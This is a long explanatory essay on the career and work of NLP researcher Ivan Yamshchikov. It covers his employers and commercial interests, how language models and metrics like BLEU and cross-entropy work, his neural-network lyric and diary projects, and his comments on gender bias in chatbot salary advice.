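# Ivan Yamshchikov on language models, machine creativity and AI risk

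## Yamshchikov's career and the ideas needed to follow his work

Ivan Yamshchikov (Иван Ямщиков) is a professor at the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt (THWS) in Germany. He researches natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. He heads the university's AI institute, CAIRO, and co-founded Pleias, a Paris company that sells data and tools for AI systems. He works in Russian and English and hosts podcasts.

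Since 2013, Yamshchikov has usually held a research post and a company post at the same time, and one of the company posts consisted largely of talking about AI in public. Evidence of what he thinks about AI therefore comes from talks and interviews, art he made with neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers), and technical papers. It helps to know who employed him when, because a talk by a company's representative is a different sort of evidence from a measured result.

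### The posts, in order

Most of the dates come from *Ivan Yamshchikov*, his faculty profile at Harbour.Space, an institute in Barcelona where he teaches short courses. The profile looks like a CV he supplied himself. Employers' own pages support its later dates quite well, but its earlier ones only in outline.

Yamshchikov's earliest listed job was as a television presenter on St Petersburg's 5th Channel, from September 2005 to November 2008. In July 2011 he joined Yandex, the Russian search company, as an analyst. From November 2013 he led a Yandex group that researched new products, and his last title, until February 2017, was manager for AI and R&D projects. For over three of his years at Yandex, he also held a fellowship in computational finance at the University of Applied Sciences Zittau-Görlitz. His doctorate, in applied mathematics, is from the technical university at Cottbus, according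 to Yandex's *Laboratory for Natural Language Processing*.

In February 2017 he co-founded Creaited Labs, a project on art and AI, and became a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, where he stayed until March 2021. Harbour.Space lists a second stint there, from June 2022 to March 2023.

A year into the Leipzig job he took a second one, as "AI evangelist" at the software company ABBYY, from February 2018 to November 2020. Software companies employ evangelists to explain a technology to outsiders and win them over to it, typically through conference talks, articles and interviews, though Harbour.Space does not list his particular duties. In a press release, ABBYY (2018) described itself as "a global provider of content intelligence services", which in practice meant software that extracts usable information from documents.

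He next became strategy director of SkillFactory, a data science and programming school. Harbour.Space dates the move to November 2020. ICT.Moscow's *Former AI evangelist at ABBYY Ivan Yamshchikov became Chief Strategy Officer* (2020) reported it on 7 December and said he still worked at the Max Planck Institute. He called SkillFactory the leader in data science training and said he meant to help make it the best school in Russia for analytics and programming.

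The dates are less clear for LEYA, a language laboratory in St Petersburg that Yandex set up with the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Russian university. Harbour.Space lists him as its head from January 2021 to July 2022. But HSE University's *Yandex and HSE* (2021) publicly announced the laboratory only on 26 April 2021, and in late May the university's academic council was still dealing with a founding plan, HSE University's *Концепция лаборатории естественного языка ВШЭ-Яндекс* (2021), that named him as the planned head. Most likely, he started his HSE job in January, since Harbour.Space lists that job with the same dates, and the laboratory was formed over the following months.

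Yamshchikov's first period with Yandex ran from 2011 to 2017, and he had a second while at LEYA. The April announcement called him a Yandex Research Fellow, Yandex listed him as "Researcher at Yandex", and Harbour.Space names Yandex as the employer for the LEYA post.

From 2022 to December 2024 he worked for Toloka, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations of their models. Harbour.Space gives his title there as "head of ecosystem strategy", while KDnuggets' *Ivan Yamshchikov* describes him as leader of the "Data Advocates team". These may be two descriptions of one job.

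The Würzburg dates are the most certain. THWS's *New professor* (2023), published on 20 June 2023, dates the official start of his research professorship to the week before, though he had been teaching master's students there since 15 March. KDnuggets calls the subject of the chair "Semantic Data Processing and Cognitive Computing", but THWS, which as his employer is the better authority, calls it natural language processing. He took over CAIRO from Magda Gregorova on 1 October 2024, according to THWS's *A New Chapter for CAIRO* (2024). He was still its head when THWS's *Katholikentag Würzburg 2026* advertised his AI talk at a Catholic congress.

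Yamshchikov was a co-founder of Pleias from February 2024. Harbour.Space lists him as its chief scientific officer from February 2024 to October 2025 and as its CPO (usually "chief product officer") from October 2024 onwards. Unless he held both titles for a year, at least one of these dates is wrong, and a one-year error in the second entry would explain the overlap. ICT Week's *Ivan Yamshchikov*, a conference speaker page, also lists him as CPO.

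He has held smaller academic posts alongside all this. Constructor University's *Prof. Ivan P. Yamshchikov* lists him as an adjunct professor of computer science, and he is an invited associate professor at ISEG, the Lisbon economics school. (Harbour.Space starts the Lisbon post in September 2021, yet HSE's plan from that May already calls him a visiting professor in Lisbon.)

### Who gains when AI looks good

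Several of these posts gave him a commercial interest in how people see AI. The link was direct at ABBYY, where his job was promotion. SkillFactory sells more courses if people believe that data skills will decide their careers. Toloka depends on other companies continuing to build models. In a 2024 company filing, reproduced in CapEdge's *Market opportunity and competitive strengths*, it expected generative AI to become its major source of revenue. Harbour.Space also lists him as an adviser to Begin Capital, in 2021 and 2022, and to Docet TI.

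Pleias is the affiliation that matters most in weighing anything Yamshchikov has said since early 2024, because he helped to found it and it gains from particular views about AI. The company sells synthetic training data and software that turns a firm's scattered documents into material that AI systems can use. It also offers openly licensed data. Its business improves if customers decide that the quality and legal origin of data matter, or that a modest model running on their own machines is enough. If Yamshchikov says that the field neglects its data, he may be correct, but the claim also helps Pleias's business.

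His academic posts also have ties to industry. Pleias, his company, lists his university, THWS, among its partners. HSE planned for Yandex to give its LEYA laboratory five million roubles a year, which was half of the first year's budget of ten million and just under a quarter of the 22 million planned for 2023. Throughout his time at ABBYY he was also a Max Planck researcher, so a single affiliation on a conference programme from 2018 to 2020 names only one of his two employers.

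Yamshchikov's jobs don't establish what he believes, or why. People often join a company because they already hold the opinion that suits it, and someone with a stake in a claim can still be right. His jobs are a reason to check his claims against other evidence, particularly claims about the merits of a product his employer sold, but not to attribute to him opinions he never voiced.

### How a language model writes

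Nearly all his research concerns programs that read or produce text, and most of them are language models. A language model is a program that has learned from text to predict what comes next. It works in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words; whole words will do for an example. Given the opening "In the evening the poet opened the", the program calculates a probability for every word in its vocabulary. With invented numbers:

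| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| window | 0.5 |
| letter | 0.25 |
| piano | 0.125 |
| all other words together | 0.125 |

The program then draws a word at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it draws "letter", it adds the word to the sentence, calculates new probabilities for what follows "opened the letter" ("and" is now likely, "window" is not), and draws again. It generates a whole poem by repeating these steps, one piece at a time.

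The person running a language model can change how it selects each word. Always choosing the most likely word tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Making the probabilities more even gives rare words a better chance and produces stranger text, some of it interesting and much of it incoherent. So a surprising line of machine-written verse may be partly the result of a setting that a person chose, not only of what the model learned.

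The probabilities come from training. At first the model's internal numbers are random and its predictions are worthless. The training software feeds it a passage, checks how much probability it gave to the word that came next, and adjusts every internal number slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. It repeats this for each word in a very large body of text. This first and largest stage is called pre-training. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the right answer is always the next word in the text. Developers can then train the model further on a smaller collection they choose, such as sample conversations for a chatbot or the works of a single poet.

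What goes on inside the model depends on its design, and the standard design changed during Yamshchikov's career. When he left Yandex in February 2017, a common choice for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM reads a text in order and carries a memory forward, in the form of a list of numbers that it updates at every word. The update for each number is:

new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × new material)

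Each gate is a value between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step. If the old memory is 0.8, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new material 0.2, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. A third gate controls how much of the memory affects the next prediction.

An LSTM has trouble retaining information over long stretches of text. If the forget gate stays at 0.9 for fifty words, only about half a percent of the original value remains (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). Training can teach a gate to stay close to 1 when something is worth keeping, but everything the network retains has to share a memory of fixed size. An LSTM could therefore maintain a manner or mood for some lines and still lose track of who the poem was about.

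The transformer, which researchers at Google published in June 2017, does not use the running memory. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words in the passage are, turns those figures into weights that add up to 1, and blends information from the words in proportion. When it is generating text, it can only use the words that came before. In the sentence "The singer put down the guitar because it was out of tune", a transformer processing "it" might give "guitar" a weight of 0.7, "singer" 0.1 and everything else a combined 0.2. The link between "it" and "guitar" is direct, so the two words could just as well be five hundred words apart. Training is also faster than with an LSTM, because the computer can process all the words of a passage at once instead of in turn. However, a passage twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Almost all of today's large language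 models are transformers.

### Two ways to score a text

THWS lists among his interests text style transfer, rewriting a text in another style while keeping its meaning, and computational creativity, the study of programs whose output people would call creative and of how to judge it. In both fields, it is hard to measure numerically how well a program has done. In its plan for LEYA, HSE expected the laboratory to lack some of the mathematics needed to describe text generation, and asked it to find strict definitions for notions such as the novelty of a sequence or a storyline. In the meantime, researchers could use simpler measures, such as BLEU and cross-entropy.

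BLEU, which began as a score for machine translation, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. It runs from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply it by 100. Say the reference is "the old singer left the city" and a program produces "the old singer quit the city". Five of the program's six words occur in the reference, which gives 5/6. Three of its five pairs of neighbouring words also occur there ("the old", "old singer" and "the city"), which gives 3/5. A version of BLEU that stops at pairs takes the geometric mean of the two fractions, the square root of 5/6 × 3/5, or about 0.71. A further factor lowers the score of an output shorter than its reference, so that a program can't score well by producing only a few safe words. Here the factor is 1 because the lengths match.

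Standard BLEU also counts runs of three and four words. The program's sentence shares one of its four three-word runs with the reference, and none of its four-word runs. Because one of the four fractions is zero, their geometric mean is zero, so a perfectly good paraphrase gets no score. If the program instead writes "the old singer left the planet", the fractions are 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3, and the score is about 0.76, even though the meaning is quite different. Researchers reduce the problem by pooling counts over thousands of sentences or by adjusting the zeros. But BLEU still measures shared wording, and a good rewrite in style transfer is supposed to change the wording.

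Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a given text, and it needs no reference text. A lower figure means that the text is closer to what the model learned. Each word in the text gets a count based on the probability the model gave it before it appeared. The count is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability: once for 1/2, twice for 1/4, three times for 1/8. (This is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability.) Cross-entropy is the average of these counts. If the model gave the words of a three-word line probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the line's cross-entropy is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per word. This is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time.

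Cross-entropy depends on the model as much as on the text. A model trained only on one songwriter's lyrics will give a low cross-entropy to lines in that songwriter's style and a higher one to a tax form, so the measure is useful for comparing styles. It is a much less reliable measure of quality. A chorus that repeats one phrase twenty times can score very low, because the model can easily predict each word after the first few repetitions. A striking new image and a random string of words both score high.

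## What he has said in talks, interviews and podcasts

In 2018 Yamshchikov wrote a short piece in English, for a wider audience, on the problem of judging machine-written text. He wrote it to draw visitors to a stand that he and Alexey Tikhonov, a computer scientist, were to have at MLconf, a machine learning conference in San Francisco on 14 November. He was then a Max Planck researcher and ABBYY's AI evangelist, but the piece promoted Creaited Labs, the art and AI project he had co-founded the year before.

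### Whether machines can be creative

Yamshchikov opened *Neurona. How we generated four new Kurt Cobain songs with RNN* with five questions: whether AI could be creative, how people become creative, what creativity means, whether anyone can measure it, and whether it is "contextual or absolute". He didn't answer any of them. He said that computer scientists and mathematicians seldom ask such questions. That was true of most of them, but researchers in computational creativity had held a yearly conference on these questions since 2010.

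Whether creativity is absolute or contextual matters most for a program that imitates. If it is absolute, a lyric is creative or not regardless of who wrote it and when. If it is contextual, it depends on what the writer had already seen. A line that a network copied from its training text is then not creative, but the same line might be if it came from someone who had never seen it. On that view, anyone judging a machine's lyric has to search the training text as well as read the lyric.

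Yamshchikov told the story of the project. In Moscow in 2016, Tikhonov showed him some experiments with recurrent neural networks. The two recorded an album with machine-written Russian lyrics, and by Yamshchikov's account 300,000 people listened to it in the first week. They followed it with Neurona, four English songs with lyrics that imitate Kurt Cobain, the singer of Nirvana. Creaited Labs then produced lounge music for coffee breaks, a jazz track for a bourbon brand and, with a composer, an orchestral piece to open a conference with 3,000 attendees. A poetry journal had accepted one of its AI-written poems.

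These projects are weak evidence that AI is creative. Yamshchikov did not offer them as proof, but he did call the field "creative AI", and a visitor to the stand could easily have concluded from the list that AI is creative. The 300,000 is his own figure, and he didn't say how he counted. Even if it is exact, it reflects curiosity as much as quality, since plenty of people will play an album once because a neural network wrote the words. A better test would have listeners judge a mix of machine-written and human songs without knowing which is which.

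Likeness to Cobain is easier to measure, for instance with the cross-entropy of a model trained on his lyrics, but a program that copied one of his songs word for word would score extremely well. Still, imitation doesn't rule out creativity. Cobain himself said he was trying to copy the Pixies when he wrote "Smells Like Teen Spirit".

The journal's acceptance counts for more, because an editor had to like the poem. Yamshchikov did not say whether the editor knew a program had written it, or how many poems he and Tikhonov read before choosing one to send. If they picked the best of a thousand, the acceptance depended in good part on their own taste.

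He also described a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, that composes melodies live and never repeats itself. Avoiding repeats is easy. A program that picks sixteen notes at random from a scale of eight has 8^16 possible melodies, about 281 trillion, and could play for years without a repeat. Producing new melodies that are worth hearing is hard. Yamshchikov wrote that "we feel that it's amazing", but admitted that he didn't know how to make this obvious to outsiders and asked readers to suggest a use for the device.

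The piece ended with a sales pitch. Creaited Labs was testing a product that personalised advertisements automatically, and Yamshchikov invited anyone with a text-based marketing campaign to run a pilot. Customers who pay for such text find it useful, but not necessarily creative.

By late 2026, anyone can ask a chatbot for lyrics in a named songwriter's style and get something passable in seconds. Machines can clearly imitate a style, but this has not helped answer Yamshchikov's questions about what creativity means and whether it is contextual.

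### Salary advice from ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025 Yamshchikov, by then head of CAIRO and an executive at Pleias, spoke to the press about a modern chatbot. He had co-written a paper on bias in the advice that language models give. The researchers asked several models what salary job applicants should aim for in a negotiation. The applicants had the same education, experience and job role, and differed only in gender.

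On 11 July, the technology news site TNW (2025) published one pair of answers, in which OpenAI's o3 model suggested $280,000 for the woman and $400,000 for the man. Yamshchikov told the site, in English, that the prompts differed by "two letters" (presumably the "fe" in "female") and that "the difference in the 'advice' is $120K a year".

The $120,000 difference is calculated correctly and puts the woman's figure 30% below the man's. But it comes from a single pair of answers, so it shouldn't be read as the typical difference. A language model generates its words partly at random, so separating the effect of gender from chance takes averages over many runs. The gap also varied by field. TNW reported the widest gaps in law and medicine, followed by business administration and engineering, and nearly identical advice for men and women in the social sciences.

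Some critics faulted the press coverage, not the research. Birchtree's blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* made this distinction in its title. TNW's headline named only ChatGPT, whereas Andrei (2025), in *ChatGPT advised women to ask lower salaries than men*, also discussed Anthropic's Claude. If rival products share the fault, a woman can't avoid it by switching chatbots.

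Yamshchikov's complaint holds for salary advice, even if it would fail for a forecast. Women earn less than men on average, and a model trained on text about the real world will reflect that, so a lower figure may be an accurate estimate of what a woman in a given job is likely to earn. But the researchers asked what the applicant should request, and a lower figure there does harm because people who open a negotiation low tend to finish low.

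A stronger reply is that flawed advice may still be better than none. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* reports that people in the United States send ChatGPT millions of messages about pay each day, and offers early evidence, which the company calls "suggestive", that the answers give workers better information. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is compatible with Yamshchikov's. A woman who had planned to ask for $200,000 gains from being told to ask for $280,000, but she still asks for less than a man with the same CV. The number of such questions also makes his point more serious, since even a small average gap would affect a great many negotiations.

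Yamshchikov also had a commercial interest, since bad news about the big chatbots could help Pleias, and the paper's measurements are better evidence than his quotation. The example is dated too, because OpenAI has moved on from o3 and a result from mid-2025 doesn't show what ChatGPT advises in late 2026.

THWS (2025) announced on 6 August that the German news magazine *Der Spiegel* had also covered the paper and that Yamshchikov had given an interview on the risks of biased AI in real decisions. THWS also had him on the programme of an online event on 3 July to help present a chatbot that his institute had developed with the *Main-Post*, a Würzburg newspaper.

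### Existential risk and the 2023 pause letter

Yamshchikov appears to have made no public statement on existential risk from AI (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects), or on the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He is not among the Russian-speaking experts who commented on the letter in T-Invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023). The lack of a statement is not evidence of what he thinks about either subject.

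### The podcasts

Yamshchikov hosts two interview shows, «Проветримся!» (roughly "Let's get some air!") in Russian and Labibay in English. Both cover AI among other subjects. On «Проветримся!» he has talked to Artyom Rodichev, who has worked on companion chatbots.

Labibay appears to have begun in Russian. PodcastAI's *Labibay* describes the show as "now in English" and lists a Russian-titled episode of almost two hours from September 2022. The episodes listed from February to July 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, covered computational chemistry, evolution and mathematical structures. The guest for the last of these was Jürgen Jost, a director of the Leipzig institute where Yamshchikov had worked.

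The listed episode closest to his own work on machine creativity came out on 11 June 2024, when he was a professor in Würzburg and had recently co-founded Pleias. He talked with Tonia Samsonova for 68 minutes about generative AI for artists. Samsonova founded Exactly.ai, a company that lets illustrators train an image generator on their own pictures. Hosting her does not mean he shares her opinions.

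## Songs, poems and a diary written by neural networks

Yamshchikov and Alexey Tikhonov made two albums with a neural network before they published any measurements of how well it wrote. "Neural Defense" (2016) has 13 Russian songs in the style of Civil Defense, the punk band led by Yegor Letov. "Neurona" (2017) has four English songs in the style of Kurt Cobain. The network wrote only the lyrics, and people chose which of them to keep.

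### Who did what on the albums

The division of labour between the people and the network is clearest for Neurona. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov collected about 200 megabytes of English poetry from the internet, according to Tech in Japan's *Neuronet composed verses in the style of "Nirvana"*. They threw out roughly half because many of the amateur poets had not mastered basic English grammar. They trained the network on the rest and then adapted it to Cobain's style. The network produced verse in bulk, and they picked the best. Yamshchikov wrote the backing tracks himself, and Rob Carroll, the fifth singer they tried, recorded the vocals. Finally, they copied the songs over the originals on old Nirvana cassettes and digitised the result to get the hiss and crackle.

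Much of what makes Neurona sound like Nirvana came from people. NVIDIA's *AI Generates Songs to Resemble Kurt Cobain* nevertheless described the songs as "entirely written by a neural network". That description is fair for the individual lines, but it omits that people chose them. NVIDIA makes the graphics chip the project used, and Creaited Labs belonged to its start-up programme.

In a Facebook post quoted in Bird in Flight's *A Neural Network Records Songs in the Style of Kurt Cobain*, Yamshchikov explained why they picked these artists, saying that the network did well with authors who preferred a "dissociated narrative" or "worked with the aesthetics of the absurd". An LSTM easily loses track of its subject after a few lines. This would be obvious in a ballad that tells a story, but in a Letov or Cobain lyric a sudden change of subject sounds like part of the style. The choice was sensible,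 but it meant that the albums tested the network on lyrics where its main weakness would show least.

One line in the Nirvana-style output particularly struck Yamshchikov and Tikhonov: "A god, who's always welcome to Iraq!" In *I Feel You*, a paper for the 2018 EVA Copenhagen conference on art and technology, they pointed out that Cobain died long before the Iraq war. The network had picked up the subject from other people's lyrics, and they felt that Cobain would have sung about the war had he lived. The example is weaker than it looks because the United States had already fought Iraq in 1991, the year Nirvana released *Nevermind*, so Cobain could have written about Iraq in his lifetime. It was also Yamshchikov and Tikhonov who saw the point of the line and selected it from the rest of the output.

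### Teaching a network to imitate an author

In *Guess Who?*, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) described a version of the method and tried to measure it. They used two collections of poetry and lyrics: 110,000 English texts by 19,000 authors, and 330,000 Russian texts by 1,700 authors. They removed all punctuation and capitalization.

Their network is an LSTM that predicts the next word. A plain LSTM of this kind receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov added more information to each word:

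1. A small LSTM reads the word's letters in both directions and summarises the spelling, which can help with grammar (an English "-ed", for example).
2. A second small LSTM does the same with the word's sounds, written in the International Phonetic Alphabet. "Night" and "knight" then look identical to this part of the network, while "cough" and "though" look quite different.
3. The program joins both summaries to the ordinary embedding and adds another list of numbers that stands for the author and the document.
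4. The main LSTM takes in the whole bundle and predicts the next word.

The network receives the author information at every word. Programmers usually supplied such a setting only once, at the start, and its effect gradually faded as the text grew longer. Repeating it keeps the network writing in the style of Poe, for example, until the end of the poem. To get Bob Marley's style instead, the user changes only the author setting.

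This design also allows the network to learn general English from all the writers in the collection and style from one of them, which matters because the samples of single authors were small. The follow-up paper by Yamshchikov and Tikhonov (2019), *Learning Literary Style End-to-end with Artificial Neural Networks*, lists 10,218 words for Shakespeare, about a third of the length of *Hamlet*, and 7,031 for the rock band Muse. A network trained on a single author reached a BLEU score of 33.0% on that author's verse, while one trained on the full collection reached 37.3%.

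### What the scores show

For the main BLEU test, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov gave each program the first line of a human quatrain, had it write three more, and compared these with the poet's own three.

| Program | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Words drawn evenly from the vocabulary | 0.35% |
| Words drawn at random with weights | 24.7% |
| Plain LSTM | 29.0% |
| LSTM with author information | 29.3% |
| Full model, with letters and sounds | 29.5% |

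The full model came first, but only by half a point over the plain LSTM. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov concluded that sound matters almost as much as the author's name, based on gains of 0.2 and 0.3 points. They gave no margin of error, and the 0.2 covers spelling as well as sound, because they added both to the model at once. The 24.7% score for weighted random words is also odd. Such words would almost never match four consecutive words of a poet's line, so standard BLEU should be close to zero. Their version of BLEU probably gave most of the credit for single words, in which case it measures vocabulary much more than verse.

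Their second measure, "sample cross-entropy", is better suited to style. They used an author's real texts to build a simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it, then calculated how badly it predicted the imitations, so a lower score means a closer match. For ten of the twelve authors they tested in the two languages, the imitation was closer to its target than to any other author in that language. The exceptions were Shakespeare, whose imitation was closer to Lewis Carroll (18.5) than to Shakespeare (19.0), and Poe, whose imitation was closer to Oscar Wilde. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov blamed the English collection, which consisted mostly of twentieth-century texts. Weighted random words scored about 68 against the English authors, so the network had learned a good deal.

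They also compared each author's real texts with other real texts by the same author. The Pushkin imitation scored 17.9 against his real texts, while his real texts scored 35.0 against each other (lower is closer). In nine of the twelve cases, the imitation was closer to the author's real texts than those texts were to each other. The network probably kept to Pushkin's most common words and phrases, while Pushkin often wrote things that were hard to predict from his other poems. A low score therefore shows only that an imitation is typical of its author.

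Neither measure detects copying. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov printed a quatrain as an example of the network's Marley style and pointed to its double negatives and the word "sunshine". But its last line, "ain t no sunshine when she s gone", reproduces the first line of Bill Withers's 1971 song "Ain't No Sunshine".

### Asking readers

Tikhonov and Yamshchikov also surveyed 140 fluent English speakers and 178 Russian speakers, whom they recruited on social media. Each person read 16 quatrains, two originals and two imitations for each of four authors. For each quatrain, the person chose one of the four authors or "an artificial neural network" as the writer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

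| Author | Original credited to the author | Imitation credited to the author | Original called machine-made | Imitation called machine-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 46% | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| Carroll | 20% | 7% | 32% | 41% |
| Marley | 40% | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Muse | 39% | 34% | 20% | 39% |
| Pushkin | 62% | 31% | 23% | 44% |
| Esenin | 56% | 61% | 29% | 29% |
| Letov | 61% | 40% | 35% | 51% |
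| Zemfira | 58% | 40% | 31% | 41% |

The authors concluded that readers who know a writer's style credit the imitation to that writer about as often as the original. The English results roughly support this if Carroll is excluded, since readers couldn't recognise the real Carroll either. The Russian results don't support it. Russian readers knew their poets much better, but they named the right one for 59% of the originals on average and only 43% of the imitations. Esenin, a lyric poet of the early twentieth century, was the only one credited with the imitation more often than the original. For Letov, whose style the first album imitated, half of the answers correctly identified the imitation as a machine's.

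When a reader credits a machine's quatrain to Shakespeare, it mainly shows that the quatrain contains things people associate with Shakespeare. The other human options were Marley, Carroll and Muse, so a "thou" would be enough to suggest him. The survey didn't ask whether the verses were good, and four lines are too few for a network's text to become incoherent. The verses were also not a fair sample of the network's output, because a program had filtered the lines for rhyme and rhythm and people had then removed quatrains with obvious mistakes. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov defended the removals by pointing out that an obvious mistake would reveal that a machine wrote the verse. That is true, but it means the survey tested the network together with its editors.

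### When a mistake is a poem

In the 2019 paper, Yamshchikov and Tikhonov listed the network's typical errors, including lines that stop abruptly, such as "at night i lay waiting for a". A colleague told them this was a perfect one-line poem because the missing word strengthens the sense of longing. They sent it with others to a poetry journal, which published it, apparently under a heading that mentioned neural networks, so the editor probably knew where it came from.

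The same seven words appear in the paper both as an error and as a published poem, and the only difference was how somebody read them. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov concluded that creativity "highly depends on the perception of the viewer". This partly answers a question Yamshchikov had left open in 2018, whether creativity is absolute or contextual.

They found the same effect in longer verses. The program generated lines separately and combined them by rhyme or rhythm, so any plot or metaphor that ran across two lines was a coincidence. They called such cases "apophenic", after apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random material. In one Carroll imitation, a line about "eyes that gleam" comes before the line "that might have seen a sudden dream", so a reader naturally assumes that the eyes saw the dream.

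### People and algorithms together

The EVA Copenhagen paper treats this human contribution as a strength. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov borrowed two terms from research on learning. An agent exploits when it uses what it already knows to get a reliable reward, and it explores when it tries things out to learn something new. Most dealings with machines are exploitation, because people want a predictable result and everyone who presses the button gets much the same one. Conversation with another person is closer to exploration, since it can go anywhere and no two people take the same path. They argued that using a program also becomes personal, more like communication than operating a tool, if the program offers enough possibilities and a way to move among them.

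One of their examples was choosing lyrics from a network's raw output, because different lines appealed to different readers. Another was a music program that represented existing pieces as points in a 16-dimensional space. As the user moved across a flat slice of that space, the program composed a new track for each position. They contrasted this with software that repaints a photograph in a given artist's style, which gives users what they already had in mind. They wanted to think of "a human AND a machine" instead of a human against a machine. They modeled this on advanced chess, in which two players each have a computer's help. It began in 1998, the year after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

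The argument is a good explanation of why Yamshchikov and Tikhonov enjoyed making the albums. Sorting through thousands of strange lines for a good one is absorbing, and two people would make different songs from them. But "communication" is too strong a word for this. A kaleidoscope also produces endless patterns, different for each person who turns it, but nobody is communicating with it. Yamshchikov and Tikhonov partly anticipated this objection. Following the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, they noted that people reject material they can find no structure in, and they proposed designing programs around such limits. That would make the output more interesting to explore, but the program would still have nothing to communicate to the user.

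Their other evidence comes from a melody that a network generated in the style of the composer Alexander Scriabin for a Moscow conference in 2017. Maria Chernova selected and orchestrated the material, and Petr Theremin led the performance. Both said they felt a "meaningful, personal interaction with another entity". There is no reason to doubt them, but they were two collaborators on the project, and the feeling doesn't establish that there was an entity. Yamshchikov was more cautious in an interview with the news agency RIA Novosti, quoted in Tech in Japan. He said machine intelligence could become a co-author, and in the same sentence called it another tool for the artist.

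### A diary with no editor

Two years later the same pair wrote *Paranoid Transformer* with Yana Agafonova of the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg. The paper describes a program that writes a disturbed person's diary without anyone choosing or correcting the entries (Agafonova, Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, 2020).

Tikhonov had built it for NaNoGenMo, an annual event for programs that write novels. The team later said that the project won. According to Post Position's *Nano-NaNoGenMo or #NNNGM* (2019), any program that outputs at least 50,000 words qualifies as an entry, so "winning" may only mean finishing, as it does in the human novel-writing month that NaNoGenMo copies.

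The program starts with GPT, an early OpenAI transformer trained on about 10,000 books. The team trained it further on about 50 megabytes of text: crypto-anarchist manifestos, cyberpunk novels, Kafka, the poet Rumi, film subtitles, and several thousand quotations and fortune-cookie messages. Each text carried two labels, one for length (QUOTE or LONG) and one for subject (CYBER or OTHER). A fortune-cookie message was labelled QUOTE and OTHER, and a manifesto LONG and CYBER. The team then had the model generate text labelled QUOTE and CYBER. Almost nothing in the training material had both labels, apart from "a few nerd jokes", so the model had to combine the brevity of a fortune cookie with the vocabulary of a manifesto.

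The text then went through two filters. Simple rules rejected passages with invented words, repeated words, two unconnected verbs in a row, or too much or too little punctuation. The rest went to the "critic", a second network based on Google's BERT, a transformer that is good at sorting texts into categories. The team trained it on about 1,000 passages they had labelled by hand, half good and half bad according to Tikhonov's project notes, *Paranoid Transformer* (2019). Bad passages were ungrammatical, dull or stupid. The team favoured disturbing passages and ones that sounded like aphorisms, and called the labelling "profoundly subjective". One entry that passed reads "a sudden feeling of austin lemons, a gentle stab of disgust". Finally, another network wrote out the entries in simulated handwriting, which was shakier where the emotion was stronger.

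Tikhonov advertised the resulting book as "completely generated by a bunch of neural networks" in a post under *Press and other coverage* on the project's web page. The description is more accurate than it was for the Cobain songs, because nobody picked out the best lines and a reader therefore sees what the program normally produces. But human taste still shaped the book through the choice of training texts, the rules and the thousand labels. Agafonova and colleagues acknowledged that the program emotionally inherits from the people who labelled its data.

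The filters had a modest effect on the text. The journal version of *Paranoid Transformer* (2020) reports that standard software scored the strength of emotion at 13.3% in the raw text, 14.2% after the rules and 15.7% after the critic. The number of different words per passage rose from 11.5 to 14.7 with the rules. It was 15.6 after the critic, but with a margin of error of 7.1, so the critic may have made no difference to this number. The team reported no tests with readers.

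### If the reader supplies the sense

Agafonova and colleagues thought readers treat machine text as a string of simple maxims, and they wanted the diary to be read differently. They proposed reading it "like insane notes of asylum patients", though the journal version replaced the patients with an extraordinary poet or language expert. Readers expect a mad narrator to be obscure, so they look for meaning in a sentence they would otherwise dismiss as a mistake. Letov's absurdism had the same effect on the first album.

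The team used reader-response theory to address whether a program is creative if its readers have to supply the sense of what it writes. Stanley Fish, the best-known figure in this school of literary criticism, held that meaning lies in the reader's mind and not in the text. On that view, readers also supply the sense of Kafka, so it would be unfair to hold this against a machine. The team wanted researchers to pay less attention to generating text and more to framing it, meaning the context in which readers meet it. Creativity then belongs to the program, the presentation and the reader together.

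They also argued statistically that a language model learns what is typical, whereas creative work is unusual, so a model has to be pushed away from the typical to produce any. For the same reason they distrusted averaged opinion, and wrote that creativity is opposed to the results of a "Gallup poll", although two of the three had relied on a poll of readers in *Guess Who?* But random words are unusual too, and the extra training mostly changed what was typical for the model, to something between Kafka and a fortune cookie. The diary is typical of that style.

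The main objection to *Paranoid Transformer* is that presenting the text as a mad narrator's diary excuses incoherence. Any broken sentence can be read as a symptom of his madness, so no output counts as a failure. Gogol's "Diary of a Madman" also has a mad narrator, a clerk who dates one entry the 43rd of April 2000, but Gogol planned the clerk's decline, and the reader can follow it step by step. In *Paranoid Transformer*, only the reader's effort connects one day's confusion with the next.

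The team's own method also counts against the strong form of their theory, that readers can find meaning in anything. If that were true, the filters would have been unnecessary. But the team judged the raw output "not close enough to any sort of creative process" and built a critic to remove most of what was wrong with it. So they did think some passages are more rewarding to read than others, and that difference is a property of the text.

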